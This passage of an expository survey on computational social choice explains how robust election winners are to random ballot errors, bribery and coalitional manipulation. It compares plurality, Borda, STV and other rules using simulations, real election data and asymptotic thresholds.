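Borda winners were usually more robust than plurality winners. Under Borda, 230 of the elections had a threshold of 0.45, and every other value occurred fewer than 90 times. Under plurality, the thresholds were spread much more evenly, and many winners lost their majority after relatively few swaps. The advantage that Procaccia and colleagues found for plurality therefore holds for the worst profile but not for typical ones.

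Boehmer and colleagues give two reasons why random swaps can change a plurality winner. A losing candidate may be second on many ballots, where a single swap gains them a point. The winner is first on the most ballots and so has the most points to lose. Under Borda, a random swap is about as likely to help a candidate as to hurt them.

Random errors are also half as large as the usual differences between candidates under plurality, but only about a sixth as large under Borda. With 100 random ballots and ten candidates, a candidate's plurality score has a standard deviation of 3 points, and one random swap on every ballot typically moves it by 1.5. A Borda score has a standard deviation of about 29 points, and the same swaps typically move it by 4.5.

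Borda loses this advantage if an error replaces the whole ballot. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, simulated large elections with random ballots, each with a 5% chance of being replaced by a new random ranking. The table shows how often the winner changed.

| Rule | Three candidates | Four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 14.9% | 17.7% |
| Borda | 15.0% | 17.7% |
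| STV | 16.2% | 22.0% |
| Ranked pairs | 18.5% | – |
| Copeland | 18.8% | 24.0% |

Heilman notes that swapping two candidates chosen at random, adjacent or not, is equivalent to replacing ballots at a suitable rate. Borda's advantage therefore depends on errors that move a candidate only one place. Heilman conjectures that Borda is the most stable of all rules that give every candidate an equal chance, give no voter much influence, and never elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head vote. Without the last condition, plurality would probably be the most stable.

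### Why a small lead can be safe

The 2021 experiments also show that the winner's lead can be a poor guide to random errors. Among plurality elections with a lead of 10 points, the thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. Two Borda elections from the same model illustrate the problem:

| Scores of the top four | Lead | What random swaps do |
|---|---|---|
| 577, 575, 535, 482 | 2 | The runner-up wins most profiles after 56 swaps, about one for every two ballots |
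| 707, 703, 642, 518 | 4 | The winner keeps a majority until about 1,350 swaps, and is the likeliest winner until more than 1,800 |

The robustness radius doesn't reflect this difference either. Boehmer and colleagues found that it tracks the winner's lead very closely, so a winner with a small lead has a small radius even if random swaps are unlikely to change the result.

In one plurality election in *On the Robustness of Winners*, the full version of Boehmer and colleagues' paper, the candidate who originally came seventh became the most likely winner after about 10% of all possible swaps. This candidate had by far the highest Borda score, so they were near the top of many ballots and needed only a few swaps to reach first place on them. A large lead was a more reliable sign of a robust winner, since every plurality winner who led by more than about 25 points had a threshold above 0.2.

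### The Mallows model

The number of swaps is unknown in practice, so it is more natural to assume that each ballot may change. The Mallows model, which Colin Mallows introduced in 1957, replaces a ballot with a random ranking whose probability is proportional to φᵈ, where d is its swap distance from the original and φ is a number from 0 to 1. If φ is 0, the ballot never changes, and if φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely. With three candidates and φ = 0.1, a ballot stays the same with probability 82% and ends up one swap away with probability 16%.

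The effect of a given φ depends on the number of candidates. With ten candidates, φ = 0.1 leaves a ballot unchanged only 39% of the time. Boehmer and colleagues therefore use a normalised noise level in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022). A level of 1 makes all rankings equally likely, and a level of 0.1 produces a tenth as many swaps on average, which is 2.25 swaps per ballot with ten candidates. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) examines how keeping φ fixed while the number of candidates varies can distort experiments.

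The 50%-winner threshold now refers to this noise level, and its values run up to about 1 instead of 0.5. On the 800 synthetic elections, the new thresholds have correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with those from fixed distances for five voting rules. The Mallows model is much faster to simulate because a computer can draw each ballot separately.

The 2022 study compared these five rules on new elections with ten candidates and 100 voters. When voters' rankings scattered around a common ranking, Copeland and Borda winners were the most robust, followed by Bucklin, STV and plurality. The gap was largest when the original ballots were completely random. In that case, thresholds averaged about 0.4 for Copeland, Borda and Bucklin and 0.2 for STV and plurality.

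Copeland's place at the top seems to conflict with Heilman's simulations, in which it was the least stable rule. One difference is that Heilman's simulated errors replaced whole ballots, and the treatment of ties probably matters too. Boehmer and colleagues count every candidate tied for first as a winner, and ties are common under Copeland because its scores are small whole numbers. In a three-candidate cycle, for example, all three candidates tie, and a rule that has to pick one may easily pick a different one after the errors.

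The rules' ranking by robustness also changes when the electorate splits into two opposed camps. Suppose 52 voters rank the candidates from c₁ to c₁₀ and 48 rank them in reverse. Then c₁ wins under all five rules. If three of the 52 voters swap c₁ and c₂, c₂ wins under Copeland and Borda. Under STV, c₂ has only three first places and drops out early, its ballots return to c₁, and c₁ beats c₁₀ by 52 votes to 48, so STV winners are more robust in such elections. Boehmer and colleagues don't consider this a virtue, since a result that depends on a small difference between the sizes of the two camps perhaps ought to be fragile.

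### Real elections

Boehmer and colleagues then applied the same noise to three sets of real results, using the rule that had decided each one:

| Data | Number of elections | 50%-winner thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 championships, 1981–2018 | 38 | average 0.36; eight below 0.1 |
| Polish city councils, 2014 | 1,317, of which 124 tied | average 0.78; seven below 0.2 and 98 below 0.5 |
| UK general elections, 1974–2019 | 12 | ten at 0.9 or above; one at 0.5 and one at 0.07 |

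In the Formula 1 data, each race is a ballot that ranks the drivers, and each season has its own points for each place. In 2007, the champion finished one point ahead of two rivals. Of the 357 possible single swaps in that season's results, 20 would have denied him the title, so one random swap had a 5.6% chance of doing so. With an average of five random swaps, the chance rose to 22%.

Championships won by the same margin can differ in how easily an error changes the winner. The 1994 champion won by one point, with eight wins, two second places and no finish in the other six races. A swap can only lower a driver in a race he won, and 10 of the 12 swaps that involved the champion would have given the title to the runner-up. Even at very low noise, the runner-up was more likely to win the title. The 2008 champion also won by one point, but he remained the most likely winner at every noise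 level up to 0.5. Across all 38 seasons, the correlation between the champion's lead and the threshold was 0.66.

Voters' full rankings were not available for the political elections, so Boehmer and colleagues treated each constituency as a ballot that ranks the parties by their local results. The party with the most seats is then the plurality winner. Only about 8% of the 1,193 Polish councils without a tie had a threshold below 0.5. The size of the lead was again only partly related to fragility, with a correlation of 0.48 between lead and threshold. The strongest party led by one seat in both Ozorków and Księżpol, but 4 of the 87 possible swaps would have changed the strongest party in Ozorków, while the result in Księżpol was very robust.

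The UK election of February 1974 was the least robust of the twelve. Labour won 301 seats and the Conservatives 297. With an average of about 13 random swaps among the 635 constituencies, Labour had an 11.7% chance of losing first place, and with about 89 swaps its chance of winning fell below half. The Conservatives' Borda score was 95 points higher, so they were in the stronger position overall. Labour won again in October by 42 seats, with a threshold of 0.5.

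These political results probably overstate how robust the winners were. If a party didn't stand in a constituency, the noise never adds it to that ballot, so a party that stood everywhere keeps an advantage over rivals that didn't, even when all the ballots are random. The model also makes every swap equally likely, so a constituency where the winning party led by ten votes is as likely to change hands as one where it led by ten thousand. Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in Formula 1, where two drivers who finished a tenth of a second apart are more likely to change places than two who finished a minute apart. They add that the data needed to weight the swaps often don't exist.

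The noise model can also distinguish between exactly tied candidates, who all have a radius of 0. In some of the 124 tied Polish councils, the tied parties' chances of winning fell at the same rate as noise increased. In many others, one party's chances fell much faster than the other's, which suggests that its position was weaker. Boehmer and colleagues propose using this difference to break ties, which matters in councils because the largest party usually forms the government.

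## How often can a small group change the winner of a large election?

A briber or a coalition can pick the ballots that matter most, while random errors affect ballots by chance. How often a few ballots can change the winner depends on the size of the electorate and how evenly its votes are split.

Under every resolute rule that isn't constant, one ballot can change the winner in some profile, however many people vote, so worst-case results can't show how often a small group has this power. Yet Condorcet wrote in 1785 that in an election with a great many voters "each voter's influence is very small" (quoted in Xia 2023, *The Impact of a Coalition*). To measure that influence, researchers draw the votes at random and then let an attacker choose the best change.

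### Typical margins

Suppose 10,000 people each choose between two candidates by tossing a fair coin. The winner's lead is typically around 100 votes, so the margin of victory is around 50 ballots, and it exceeds 130 only about 1% of the time. The margin grows in proportion to the square root of the number of voters, so with a million voters it is around 500. If each voter instead has a 51% chance of choosing a particular candidate, the margin is about 1% of the votes in any large electorate.

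In the 2012 paper on computing the margin, Xia proved that with more candidates the margin also behaves in one of these two ways. The theorem assumes that the number of candidates is fixed and that voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, which gives every ranking a positive probability. As the number of voters n grows, the margin is then either of order √n or of order n. In the first case, for any probability below 1, there is a constant β such that the margin lies between √n/β and β√n with at least that probability. In the second case, the margin is almost certainly at least some fixed share of the voters.

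The theorem covers every scoring rule, approval voting, Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs, Bucklin, plurality with runoff and STV. Under all of these, each ballot adds fixed amounts to a list of totals, and the winner depends only on the order of the totals. Under Borda, the totals are the candidates' scores. Under STV, there is one total for each candidate in each possible set of remaining candidates, and it counts the ballots that rank the candidate first within that set. With four candidates, this makes 32 totals.

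In the expected profile, each ranking has exactly its average share of the votes. If two totals differ in this profile, the gap between them grows in proportion to n, and reversing it takes a number of ballots of order n. If they are equal, chance usually separates them by an amount of order √n in the actual election, and an attacker can reverse them by changing a number of ballots of that order. The margin is therefore of order √n if the winner depends on how chance breaks such ties, and of order n otherwise. In the graph of profiles coloured by winner, the expected profile lies on a border between two colours if the margin is of order √n, and inside a region if it is of order n.

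An expected tie between two candidates doesn't always put the expected profile on a border between winners. Suppose that 40% of voters are expected to rank a first, 30% b and 30% c. Under plurality, the tie between b and c doesn't matter, and the margin is about 5% of the voters. Under STV, the same first places can produce a much smaller margin. Suppose nearly all of b's supporters rank a second and nearly all of c's supporters rank b second. If b drops out first, a wins with about 70%, but if c drops out first, b wins with about 60%. With 10,000 voters, the last round isn't close, but the gap between b and c in the first round is typically around 80 votes, so changing about 40 ballots is enough to change the winner.

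The robustness radius follows the same pattern, since for a fixed number of candidates it stays within a constant factor of the margin.

Under impartial culture, all candidates are equally strong on average, so the expected profile is a tie and the margin is of order √n. A lasting advantage for one candidate can break the tie, but for a fixed number of voters, the margin grows only gradually with the size of the advantage. Among 10,000 voters, an advantage of 50.1% to 49.9% gives an expected lead of only 20 votes, much less than the random variation of about 100.

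### Manipulation, bribery and control together

Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, extended the result to any attack that changes the totals by fixed amounts, such as adding, deleting or replacing ballots. The attacker may want to elect a given candidate, stop one from winning, or change the winner to anyone else. In a large random election with n voters, the number of operations needed is almost always 0, of order √n, of order n, or infinite.

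The minimum number of operations an attacker needs is 0 when they already have the result they want. Under impartial culture with m candidates, this happens in about one election in m for an attacker who wants to elect a given candidate. The minimum is infinite when no number of operations is enough, as when a coalition tries to gain by misreporting in a two-candidate majority vote.

The theorem covers the margin of victory, constructive and destructive bribery, control by adding or deleting voters, and the size of the smallest manipulating coalition. It doesn't cover adding or deleting candidates, or splitting candidates or voters into groups.

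The proof sets up an integer program for each order of the totals that would give the attacker the desired result. The program finds the fewest operations that close the gaps between totals, and a general theorem on integer programs bounds this number by a constant times the largest gap. Since all the gaps are of order √n or n, the number of operations is too.

Some unusual rules behave differently. Suppose that b wins a two-candidate election only with a lead of at least n^0.75 votes, which is 1,000 votes when n is 10,000. If each voter chooses by a fair coin toss, about 500 ballots must change for b to win with 10,000 voters, and about 500,000 with 100 million. This number grows faster than √n but more slowly than n. Doubling every ballot can change the winner under this rule, which can't happen under the rules that the theorem covers.

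Xia concludes that computational hardness may be a weak barrier, because an attacker can estimate how many operations are needed without doing any computation. This seems to help the attacker only a little, since they still have to find out which ballots to change. The theorem doesn't show how large n must be before the pattern appears.

### The chance that a coalition of a given size succeeds

An attacker may have only a limited number of people, B. The 2023 paper asks how likely it is that B voters can change the result. Under impartial culture, with three or more candidates, that probability is of order

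min(B/√n, 1)

for STV, ranked pairs, Schulze, maximin, Copeland and every scoring rule with whole-number points. The same formula holds for manipulation and for the margin of victory. For a single manipulator, the best general lower bound had been the one of order 1/n⁶⁷ from the quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

Two candidates show where the formula comes from. The lead varies over a range of about √n votes, and values near zero are all about equally likely. Changing B ballots reverses any lead below about 2B, so the chance that this is enough grows in proportion to B/√n. Here the constant can be worked out, and it is about 1.6:

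| Ballots that may change | B/√n with 10,000 voters | Chance that they can change the winner | The same chance with a million voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 16% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 68% | 8% |
| 100 | 1 | 95% | 16% |

For three or more candidates, the theorem doesn't give the constants, and Xia warns that they may grow exponentially with the number of candidates. With 10,000 voters, the chance that a single voter can manipulate is on the order of 1%, but the figure for a particular rule could be several times higher or lower. The formula is more reliable for comparisons. A coalition of ten voters has roughly ten times the chance of a single voter, and quadrupling the electorate halves the chance for any small coalition.

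Manipulation and the margin follow the same formula, which is surprising because manipulability and robustness are independent in individual elections. The number of manipulators needed and the number of ballots a briber must change differ only by a constant factor, as a three-candidate Borda election shows. Suppose a leads b narrowly and c is further behind. A briber who changes a ballot from a, c, b to b, c, a cuts a's lead over b by 4 points. A coalition to elect b must consist of voters who already prefer b to a. Those whose true ranking is b, a, c or c, b, a can submit b, c, a instead, which cuts the lead by only 1 point per voter. The coalition therefore needs about four times as many voters as the briber needs ballots. Under impartial culture, about a sixth of the electorate has each of these two true rankings, so there are enough voters for a coalition of order √n.

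Xia also considered a coalition that wants to elect the candidate with the lowest score, which is much harder. This is impossible under veto. Under every other scoring rule, the chance of success is of order min(B/√n, 1)^(m−1), because all the gaps between the candidates have to be small at the same time. With four candidates, 10,000 voters and B = 10, this is of order 0.1% instead of 10%.

### Electorates that aren't uniform

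Critics have long objected that impartial culture is unrealistic. The 2023 paper quotes the political scientist Hannu Nurmi, who wrote that impartial culture and a related model "are poor proxies of political electorates". Xia answers with a more general model, in which an imaginary adversary picks each voter's probability distribution over rankings from a given set to make the election as easy to influence as possible, and the voters then draw their rankings independently. If every distribution in the set gives each ranking at least some fixed positive probability, the probability that B voters can change the winner is never of a higher order than min(B/√n, 1), for any rule based on the kind of totals described above.

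For the common rules, the worst case reaches this order whenever the adversary can balance the electorate. For example, half of the voters may lean towards one set of rankings and half towards another, so that all rankings are equally common on average although no voter is neutral.

The votes must still be independent. If another adversary can see the ballots and then alter a fixed share of them, however small, the chance that a single voter can change the winner no longer falls to zero as the electorate grows. The adversary can create a near-tie whenever altering that share of ballots is enough to produce one.

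Voters who respond to the same events may move together, which instead makes near-ties rarer. Suppose there are two candidates, a's expected share of the vote is equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 55%, and voters then decide independently. With 10,000 voters, the chance that one ballot can change the winner is about 0.2%, against 1.6% under impartial culture, where everyone tosses a fair coin. With a million voters it is about 0.002%, compared with 0.16%, because in this model the chance falls in proportion to 1/n. The upper bound still holds, since it applies at every level of support, but impartial culture greatly overstates how often one ballot can change the winner in such an electorate.

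### Coalitions of any size

The formula min(B/√n, 1) applies to all the common rules, so it doesn't distinguish between them. To compare rules, researchers often put no limit on the coalition's size and ask how often the voters who prefer some other candidate to the winner could elect that candidate.

Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush proved in 1996 that, under impartial culture, the chance that some coalition can manipulate the election tends to 1 as the electorate grows, for maximin and every scoring rule except veto. In *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) calculated a lower limit for STV of about 17% with three candidates, 35% with four, 50% with five and 88% with ten.

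Plurality with runoff is the same rule as STV when there are three candidates, but with four or more its limit is 1. Suppose four candidates are equally popular and c is winning. Half of the voters then prefer a to c. If 70% of that half put a first and the other 30% put b first, the first places are about 35% for a, 27.5% for b, 25% for c and 12.5% for d. So a meets b in the runoff and wins with about 52%. This plan would not work in the same way under STV, because d drops out first and d's ballots can keep c in the race.

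### When one ranking is more common

In the Perturbed Culture model, which Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1967, each voter has the same fixed ranking with probability θ and a completely random ranking otherwise, so a larger θ means more agreement among voters. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) proves that plurality, plurality with runoff and STV each have a threshold in this model. In a large electorate, some coalition can almost always manipulate if θ is below the threshold, and almost never if θ is above it.

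For plurality with m candidates, the threshold for θ is (m−2)/(3m−2). The leading candidate, whom the common ranking puts first, has a share θ + (1−θ)/m of the first places. A share (1−θ)/2 of the voters prefer a given rival to the leader. They can elect that rival if their share is larger than the leader's, which is true when θ is below the threshold.

The threshold for plurality with runoff is (m−3)/(5m−3), because the coalition has to lift two candidates past the leader to keep the leader out of the runoff. With four candidates, the thresholds are 0.2 for plurality and 1/17, or about 0.059, for plurality with runoff.

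An electorate of 10,000 with four candidates and θ = 0.1 lies between the two. About 3,250 voters rank the leader first and about 2,250 rank each rival first, while about 4,500 prefer any given rival to the leader. Under plurality, those 4,500 can elect the rival by all voting for that candidate. Under plurality with runoff, they must keep the leader out of the runoff, which takes 3,250 votes for the rival and 2,125 for a second candidate, who already has about 1,125 from other voters. They fail because this requires 5,375 votes.

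In this example, the expected profile under plurality lies inside the leader's region, so the margin is of order n. The margin is about 500 ballots, but the smallest manipulating coalition has about 1,000 members, because voters who prefer the rival don't rank the leader first and so cannot reduce the leader's first-place count. A large margin therefore doesn't rule out manipulation if coalitions can be of any size.

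Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, found the thresholds for the other standard rules that use rankings. Some of these rules need a definition:

- Young elects the candidate who can become the Condorcet winner with the fewest voters removed.
- Baldwin works like STV but eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score. Nanson eliminates everyone with a below-average Borda score.
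- Kemeny chooses the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' preferences between pairs of candidates and elects the candidate at the top. Slater does the same with the results of head-to-head votes.
- Black elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the Borda winner.
- Coombs repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places. Kim–Roush eliminates everyone with more last places than average.

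| Rules | Threshold | 4 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| STV | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality with runoff | (m−3)/(5m−3) | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young | 1/7 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson | (m−2)/(4m−5) | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Plurality | (m−2)/(3m−2) | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Black, Slater, Copeland | 1/4 | 0.25 (for Copeland, depends on ties) | 0.25 |
| Coombs | (m−1)/(3m−1) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
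| Bucklin | (m−2)/(2m−2) | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Borda | (m−2)/(m+1) | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Kim–Roush | (m−2)/m | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Borda winners usually withstood random swaps better than STV winners, but against a coalition STV is the safest rule and Borda is one of the least safe. This is because a coalition can push the winner down on every member's ballot, and these changes don't cancel out as random swaps do.

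### Winners whom no coalition can unseat

Most of these thresholds come from stronger versions of the Condorcet winner condition. Each version applies to certain voting rules. Under those rules, a candidate who meets the condition wins, and no group of voters who all prefer another candidate can get that candidate elected.

- A super Condorcet winner has more than the average number of first places in every set of two or more candidates that includes them. This protects c under STV.
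- A pair-safe Condorcet winner c satisfies the following for any rivals d and e, who may be the same. More voters prefer c to both d and e than prefer d to c. This protects c under maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze and Young.
- For a set-safe Condorcet winner c, take any rival d and any set of rivals that includes d, and suppose that everyone who prefers d to c ranks the whole set above c. On average, c must still have the support of more than half of the electorate against the members of the set. This protects c under Baldwin, Nanson and Kemeny.
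- A resistant Condorcet winner c is one whom more than half of all voters prefer to both d and e, for any two rivals d and e. This protects c under every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner.

Under STV, a coalition that wants to elect d instead of c must make c drop out in some round while d is still in the race. Everyone who honestly ranks c first among the candidates left in that round prefers c to d, so none of them joins the coalition, and c keeps all their votes. In the Perturbed Culture model, the leader c has an expected share of θ + (1−θ)/k among any k candidates, which is above the average of 1/k for every positive θ. A candidate with more than the average share cannot have the fewest votes, so c cannot drop out. The threshold for STV is therefore 0.

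Under maximin, supporters of d can't raise d's score against c, but they can lower c's score against another rival e by ranking e above c. The only votes c then keeps against e are from voters who prefer c to both d and e. If these voters outnumber those who prefer d to c, d still loses. In the model, a share θ + (1−θ)/3 of voters prefer the leader to both d and e. This is more than the (1−θ)/2 who prefer d to the leader when θ is above 1/7, and more than half of the electorate when θ is above 1/4. These are two of the thresholds in the table.

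A winner can be safe from manipulation and still lose if one vote changes. In one of Durand's examples, 11 voters use STV. Five rank the candidates b, a, c, four rank them a, c, b, and two rank them c, a, b. Candidate c is eliminated, and a beats b by 6 votes to 5. Since a has 4 of the 11 first places and beats both rivals head to head, a is a super Condorcet winner, which certifies that no coalition can gain by misreporting. But if one of the two voters who rank c first swaps a and b, then b wins by 6 to 5, so the radius and the margin are both 1. Robustness covers this change even though the voter, who prefers a to b, would regret it.

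The certificates are sufficient but not necessary. In the same example, a is not pair-safe, because only four voters prefer a to both rivals and five prefer b to a. Still, no coalition can manipulate the election under maximin. Dodgson's rule has the same threshold as Baldwin, but a set-safe winner can still lose to a coalition under Dodgson's rule.

### Tests on real preferences

Durand tested the thresholds on 11,215 preference profiles based on Netflix ratings and 10,044 based on political elections. The election data were collected by FairVote, an American organisation that promotes ranked voting. Each profile has 3 to 11 candidates and at least 1,000 voters. A program searched for a successful coalition under each rule.

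In the earlier paper, Durand found that STV resisted manipulation by every coalition in about 96% of the profiles in each collection. A super Condorcet winner, which guarantees this resistance, existed in 94% of the Netflix profiles and 96% of the FairVote profiles, so it accounts for nearly all of STV's resistance.

The 2026 tests, on profiles with at least five candidates, also confirmed the families in the table. Within the maximin family, and within the Baldwin family, manipulability rates differed by less than half a percentage point, apart from some uncertainty about Dodgson's rule. With five candidates, ranking the rules by threshold gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how often coalitions could manipulate them. The model predicts that plurality with runoff becomes as manipulable as the maximin family at nine candidates, but in the Netflix data this happened at seven or eight.

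The model's predictions were less accurate for rules that depend on lower places on the ballot. Coombs was more manipulable than predicted, Bucklin was usually less so with many candidates, and Kim–Roush and veto had almost the same rate. This is probably because the common ranking always puts the same candidate last, while the leader gets no fewer last places than most of the others.

These tests support the model's ranking of the rules much more strongly than its description of voters. In a large electorate the model predicts a rate of almost 0 or almost 1, but real collections have rates in between, and the FairVote rates are well below the Netflix rates. There is also less evidence than the number of profiles suggests, because the researchers made them by slightly altering 2,243 original Netflix profiles and only 162 original FairVote profiles. They also filled in incomplete FairVote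 ballots at random.

Durand accepts that the model is unrealistic and compares it with the Ising model in physics, which describes individual atoms crudely but explains why a magnet suddenly loses its magnetism when heated. The comparison is fair when the model is used to rank voting rules, because the model needs only the number of candidates and still predicts most of the order in both collections. The comparison wouldn't justify using the thresholds to estimate how likely manipulation is in a particular election.

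Another objection is that thousands of voters could hardly coordinate insincere votes. De Panafieu and colleagues therefore interpret these rates as a measure of regret after an honest vote. The rates measure how often a group of voters could see from the result that, by voting differently together, they would have elected someone they all preferred to the winner.
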